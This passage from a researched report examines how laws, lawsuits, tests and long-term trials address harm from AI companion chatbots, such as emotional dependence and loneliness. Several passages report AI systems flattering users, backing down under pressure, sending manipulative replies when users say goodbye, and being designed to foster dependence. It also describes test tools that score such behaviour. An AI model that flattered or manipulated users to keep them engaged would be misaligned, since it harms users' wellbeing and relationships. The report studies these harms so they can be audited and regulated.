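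In the United States, three advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, in January 2025. They alleged that Luka had marketed Replika deceptively and designed it to encourage emotional dependence. That September, the Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's maker, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and make money from users' engagement. Such orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

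In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the most prominent court case, Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, says in TechRadar's *'Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool'* that the court treated AI companions as a product, which allowed the family to sue over defects. The May 2025 ruling was preliminary and decided which claims could proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

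Gordon-Tapiero argues that courts could treat emotional dependence itself as a defect, or make companies give up profits they earned unjustly. She thinks litigation can adapt to new technology faster than detailed regulation. It might also cover designs that no legislature has thought of. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and lawyers are much more likely to take a case about a death than one about someone's grief over a changed AI companion. A confidential settlement also gives other companies little guidance about what they must change.

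### What a notice cannot do

The Commission hopes that disclosure will help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Disclosure helps when someone might mistake a chatbot for a person, but most of the people in the earlier sections knew they were talking to a chatbot. They included the ASHAs who believed the peer-story chatbot's wrong answers and the users who felt guilty towards their companions. Reminding them every three hours is unlikely to change much.

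A more useful notice would tell people something they don't know, such as that the company will replace the model next month or that an assistant stores everything in the group chat. Of the laws here, only China's requires anything like the first notice, and only when a whole service ends.

Laws that cover only companion products also miss people who become attached to other products, such as DiNello, who confided in ChatGPT. Rules for children leave out most of the adults in this report, including the 40-year-old woman who felt obliged to back up her Replika's chats. Newer proposals often focus on children too. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law*, for example, would prohibit companion features considered unsafe for minors. It makes sense to protect children first because they have less experience of relationships and adults already make many decisions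 for them.

The requirement to show harm causes a different problem, because a threshold of serious injury suits sudden disasters better than small losses spread over many people. Lawmakers need some threshold, or companies would face lawsuits over disappointing conversations. The AI Act does recognise harm to groups, but none of the flatmates' unsettled quarrels would count as significant harm on its own, and it would be hard to prove that the assistant had prolonged any of them.

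### Should the law limit dependence?

Supporters of strict limits argue that AI companions exploit people who are poorly placed to resist. In an article in The Tribune, researchers describe an 84-year-old woman in Hubei province who spent up to ten hours a day watching videos with AI characters, paid thousands of yuan for the service and handwrote love letters to one of the characters. They fear a "loneliness spiral", in which lonely people become more sensitive to rejection, turn to a chatbot because it feels safer, and end up lonelier. They think China's restrictions could help break this spiral, and want Australia to extend its online protections to cover such harm.

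The spiral the researchers propose is plausible but not established, and one woman's story can't show how often it happens. The researchers also acknowledge some evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness.

Amy Sutton, a therapist in Britain, worries about what would happen if that relief disappeared. In TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'*, she blames much of the demand for companions on the loss of places such as pubs and youth clubs and on poor mental health services. Banning the apps wouldn't bring back those places or improve those services. She also thinks some people can practise being open with an AI system before they risk it with a person. Chinese users have already lost companions because companies removed features instead of complying.

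Banning companies from inducing dependence that damages real relationships is also open to an objection of principle, because officials have to decide which attachments are excessive and which relationships count as damaged. They could easily misjudge a case such as a housebound widow who talks to an AI companion for four hours a day, since she may have few other relationships to damage. In China, the article of the measures that contains this ban also forbids content that conflicts with "socialist core values", which shows how easily a rule about people's welfare can be combined with one about their opinions. A company can also identify dependent users only by monitoring some of their most private conversations.

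The reply is that the company already controls these relationships, and may earn more when people can't stop using its service. This is a strong argument for regulating the company's conduct, but a weaker one for letting the state decide how attached an adult may be. China's regulators seem to have reconsidered one such restriction. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a draft that banned services from simulating family relationships for elderly users. The final text keeps such a ban only for minors, and encourages companies to develop companionship for older people.

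The two sides agree more on design than on bans. Sutton also wants more regulation, and complains that most AI tools don't help people move on from them. A rule like China's on how apps respond when users leave would address some of her concern without taking a companion away from anyone. The widow could talk to hers for as long as she liked. The regulator would only need to check what the app did after she said goodbye, without judging whether talking to it was good for her.

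## Can testing and auditing detect harm that builds up over a relationship?

A regulator can find out how a companion app responds to a goodbye by typing one and reading the reply. It is much harder to find out how using the app for four hours a day has affected a housebound widow. A single conversation would not show whether she is less lonely than she would have been without it, or whether she has stopped phoning her sister.

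### What developers and institutes test

Single replies are the easiest thing to test. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 100 prompts to 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings or confiding in the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year.

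Companies test for related problems. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. On more than 1,000 conversations, automated scoring rated an updated GPT-5 as behaving the way OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI had presented that previous version as an improvement on emotional reliance, so a company's claim of improvement is weak evidence without test results. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the remaining 3% doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

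Anthropic's Petri, a tool released in October 2025, tests assistants in simulated conversations. One AI model plays the user over many turns, and another scores the transcript for problems such as sycophancy. This can catch an assistant that gives sensible advice at first but backs down when the user keeps pushing.

All of these tests score what the assistant writes. Because they use simulated users, they can't measure how reading it every night affects a real person, such as whether that person starts to neglect a sister.

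### Nine failures in ninety days

Suppose 0.5% of an assistant's replies fail a test, for instance by flattering a user who needed a warning. Someone who receives 20 replies a day for 90 days can expect nine failures among the 1,800. If the failures occur at random, the chance of getting none is about 1 in 8,000.

A small test can easily miss a failure rate like this. A sample of 100 replies has a 61% chance of containing no failures, and a tester would need about 600 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The well-being app Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, someone who said goodbye every day would get about five manipulative replies a year.

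An average can also hide failures that are concentrated among a few users. If all the failures in the example fell on 2% of users, as the manipulation did in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the replies to those users would fail, or 450 in 90 days. Everyone else would get no failures, and the company could still truthfully report a rate of 0.5%.

The count doesn't measure severity either. Praising bad poems nine times does little harm, but telling a man nine times that his sister is to blame for their quarrel might lead them to stop speaking.

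### When every reply passes

Harm is harder to detect when no individual reply is at fault. For example, a woman might talk to an assistant about her day every evening for three months, and each reply might be kind, accurate and free of pressure. By the end, she has stopped ringing her sister because she has already talked everything through with the assistant. The assistant would still get full marks on a test that graded each of its 1,800 replies separately.

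Ferrario and colleagues describe a similar case between people. A popular entomology teacher who plays the clarinet has to teach a course on the history of music. He has read a few books over the summer and answers questions confidently but vaguely. His pupils come to treat him as an expert, although no single answer convinced them. An assistant can become someone's confidant in the same gradual way.

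*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of judging such cases. A long relationship can change what a user wants, but engineers usually treat those wants as fixed and check whether the system satisfies them. Socioaffective alignment therefore concerns how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological system it forms with its user, and how each changes the other. In the woman's case, this means asking whether feeling better tonight will leave her worse off later, whether her new preferences are really her own, and whether the assistant's company leaves room for other people's.

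There is some evidence that people's preferences do change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers assigned some of them to personal topics, and more than 40% of those conversations involved emotional support. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would talk to AI or to a person about personal issues. According to the paper, AI support changed people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

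Friends and spouses also change what people want, so a change in preferences isn't harmful in itself. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues judge a relationship by whether it supports basic psychological needs, which psychologists usually list as autonomy, competence and connection with others. This standard doesn't set a threshold for passing an audit, and the needs can conflict. An assistant might make a disabled man more independent, but he might then see fewer people because he no longer needs their help. Auditors can still use the standard to decide what to measure, and they have to measure it over more than one conversation.

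### Trials that last for weeks

The best-known long trial came from MIT and OpenAI, and seems to be the one that produced the findings on preferences. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The paper's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported some effects of the assigned conditions, so accounts based on it are out of date. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better than not using one.

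The trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had the same limit, but varied the assistant's character more. The researchers altered the internal workings of Meta's Llama model to produce five versions, from very cold to very warm. People talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. In the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse.

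About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The label describes how people's ratings changed, not a clinical condition. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Still, a test that stopped after the first conversation would have overestimated the warm versions' appeal and missed the later changes.

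In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while others carried on as usual. After 28 days, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the second, and ate more dinners alone. Fréget suggested to Fortune that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

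This is the strongest evidence of harm from any of these trials, but it has two limits. The comparison group had no daily task, so dwelling on personal problems every day might have had the same effect without any AI. The trial also had more than 12,000 people, enough to detect a change of roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation, so a reliable effect could still be small.

A smaller Canadian trial did give everyone a task. First-year students spent a few minutes a day texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting to a supportive AI or writing one sentence in a journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups (The Star, *Lonely?*, 2026). The comparison wasn't quite fair to the chatbot, because the student pairs had met briefly in person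 and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026).

Other studies report benefits from chatbots. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which 15 minutes a day with a friendly chatbot reduced loneliness over a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also cites a six-week study in which students with a well-being companion did better than students without one. In a New York pilot, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though Osmonbekov mentions no comparison group.

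These results may not conflict. Relief straight after a chat doesn't rule out harm later, just as a drink can relax someone every evening and still leave them worse off after a month. The studies also involved different people and products, and an app built to improve students' well-being may do them good even if an hour of complaining to a general-purpose chatbot doesn't.

### An agreeable assistant, and none at all

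In two further trials, the harm would be very hard to find by reading the assistant's replies. In one, Americans discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or with none (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). After three weeks, people with the agreeable assistant spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, but enjoyed it slightly less (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for advice as to ask close friends and family. The software wiped the chat history after each conversation, so the effect didn't depend on the assistant remembering earlier ones.

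This result is less certain than the one about advice because the measure of satisfaction was exploratory. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of people who tried all three styles wanted to continue with the agreeable one.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than thirty AI assistants for regular ChatGPT users, for either 14 days or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Those in the 14-day group became less lonely and saw more people in person than those in the one-day group. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

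An AI assistant could plausibly cause harm without giving a single bad reply. A man who gets a perfect recipe from ChatGPT, for example, hasn't phoned his father to ask for it. In the study where people gave up AI, the effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move an average person past about 4 in every 100 others. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and those who expected the break to make them more sociable may have reported that it did. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks later, but only 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group answered that survey.

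| Trial | People | Length | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, personal or other topics | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Kirk, Davidson and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold assistant | No significant difference in social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Daily personal AI chats or usual life | Loneliness rose |
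| UBC News | 296 | 2 weeks | AI, fellow student or journal | AI no better than the journal |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Agreeable or neutral assistant | Satisfaction with social contact 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower |

None of these six trials lasted longer than four weeks, whereas Roschelle has had her Alexa for years.

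### Are heavy users worse off?

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This doesn't prove that heavy use does damage, because the trial didn't assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily. Lonely people may have used it more, just as people in more pain tend to take more painkillers.

Following people for longer helps a little. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months, according to 404 Media. The study found that loneliness preceded more chatbot companionship, which in turn preceded more loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through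 that, to lower well-being. The order of events makes a causal explanation more likely, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could still cause both the companionship and the loneliness.

Daily time spent is therefore a poor sign of harm. A rule that flagged everyone above two hours a day would catch the widow but miss the man with the recipes. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who used AI for longer each day didn't benefit any more from stopping, though people who had held their accounts for longer did.

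### Can an audit certify trust?

Some researchers doubt that better tests would solve the problem. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that trust is a moral relationship, which people build over time through honesty, respect and care, and that a system doesn't become trustworthy by meeting a standard. An explanation of an AI decision can satisfy a regulator but mean nothing to the patient. A company can collect certificates without changing how it treats anyone. People whom institutions have spied on or discriminated against may be right to distrust a system that passes every check. The paper draws on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which holds that people become persons through their relationships, and recommends long-term collaboration with the communities that will use a system.

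They are right that no certificate can create trust or oblige anyone to feel it, but an audit can be useful without certifying trust. An accountant can find out whether a charity's treasurer has been stealing, even though she can't make donors trust the charity. An auditor of AI companions could likewise examine conduct (what the app does when users try to leave), incentives (whether the company rewards its staff or its models for time spent in the app) and outcomes (whether users see less of their friends). Researchers can also measure calibrated trust, as they did with the health workers in Rajasthan.

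A relationship that feels trusting is weak evidence that the trust is deserved, as those health workers showed when they trusted an invented colleague. Long collaboration with a community could uncover problems that an outsider would not think to test for, but it could also make everyone involved reluctant to report them. Amugongo and colleagues say that standards and audits alone can't produce trust, which leaves room for using audits alongside long collaboration.

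### Finding harm without reading everyone's chats

Any method for detecting harm that builds up over time needs information about the relationship, which the user may consider private. Methods differ in how much information they need and whose private details they expose.

Long randomised trials give the best evidence of cause and effect, and they can do so without access to participants' conversations. Zhao and colleagues could have detected the change in loneliness using only questionnaires and a record of who had access. The main weakness of these trials is that they study volunteers for weeks, and it would be wrong to assign someone to years of dependence. Researchers may also have to give up some independence to get access to a company's data. Four of the OpenAI–MIT trial's eleven authors worked for OpenAI, though participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their individual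 data, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

Donated chat logs can reveal patterns that users don't notice or misremember. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial ended, people in the 14-day group said they were using AI much less than the other participants reported. Records from the 326 people who agreed to share them showed no reliable difference in ChatGPT use. The two results could both be accurate, because the survey covered all AI use and more people answered it. The records contained only times and counts, which protect privacy well but don't let researchers distinguish comfort from manipulation. Researchers can do that with full transcripts, but these also include private details about friends who never agreed to share them, such as miscarriages, debts and quarrels. A reasonable compromise would be to analyze the transcripts on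 the user's own device and send researchers only the totals.

Interviews with people who have stopped using an AI companion would fill the biggest gap in the evidence, because most studies recruit current users. Former users might describe pressure they didn't recognise at the time, and they can choose what to keep private. But their memories may be unreliable, and a few interviews can't show how common such pressure is.

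Group-level measures, such as asking both flatmates whether their quarrel is settled, can detect harm to people who never used the assistant. They require everyone's consent, and the questions themselves can reveal private information. For example, a husband might learn that his wife has an AI companion only when he gets a survey about it.

Incident reports are good for detecting rare disasters, such as a suicide after months of conversation, but bad for detecting slow dependence, because no single event marks the change when, for example, a user gradually stops calling her sister. The number of reports is also hard to interpret unless the company discloses how many people use the product. Reports intrude on the privacy of few users, but those users may be in serious trouble, or dead and unable to consent.

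The most intrusive method is for the company to scan everyone's conversations for signs of dependence. Suppose 2,000 of an app's million users are dependent, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,800 people correctly and 9,980 wrongly, so about 85% of those flagged would not be dependent. That might be acceptable if the app only sent them a gentle message, but it would be much harder to defend if an employee then read their conversations or called a relative.

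Companies could learn a lot about this kind of harm without researchers reading anyone's conversations. Before releasing an update like OpenAI's flattering one, a company could ask for volunteers and randomly give them the old or the new version for three months. Outside researchers would ask them each month how lonely they feel and who they have seen. About 1,600 people on each version would be enough to detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. Besides the volunteers' answers, the researchers would only need to know which version each person had.
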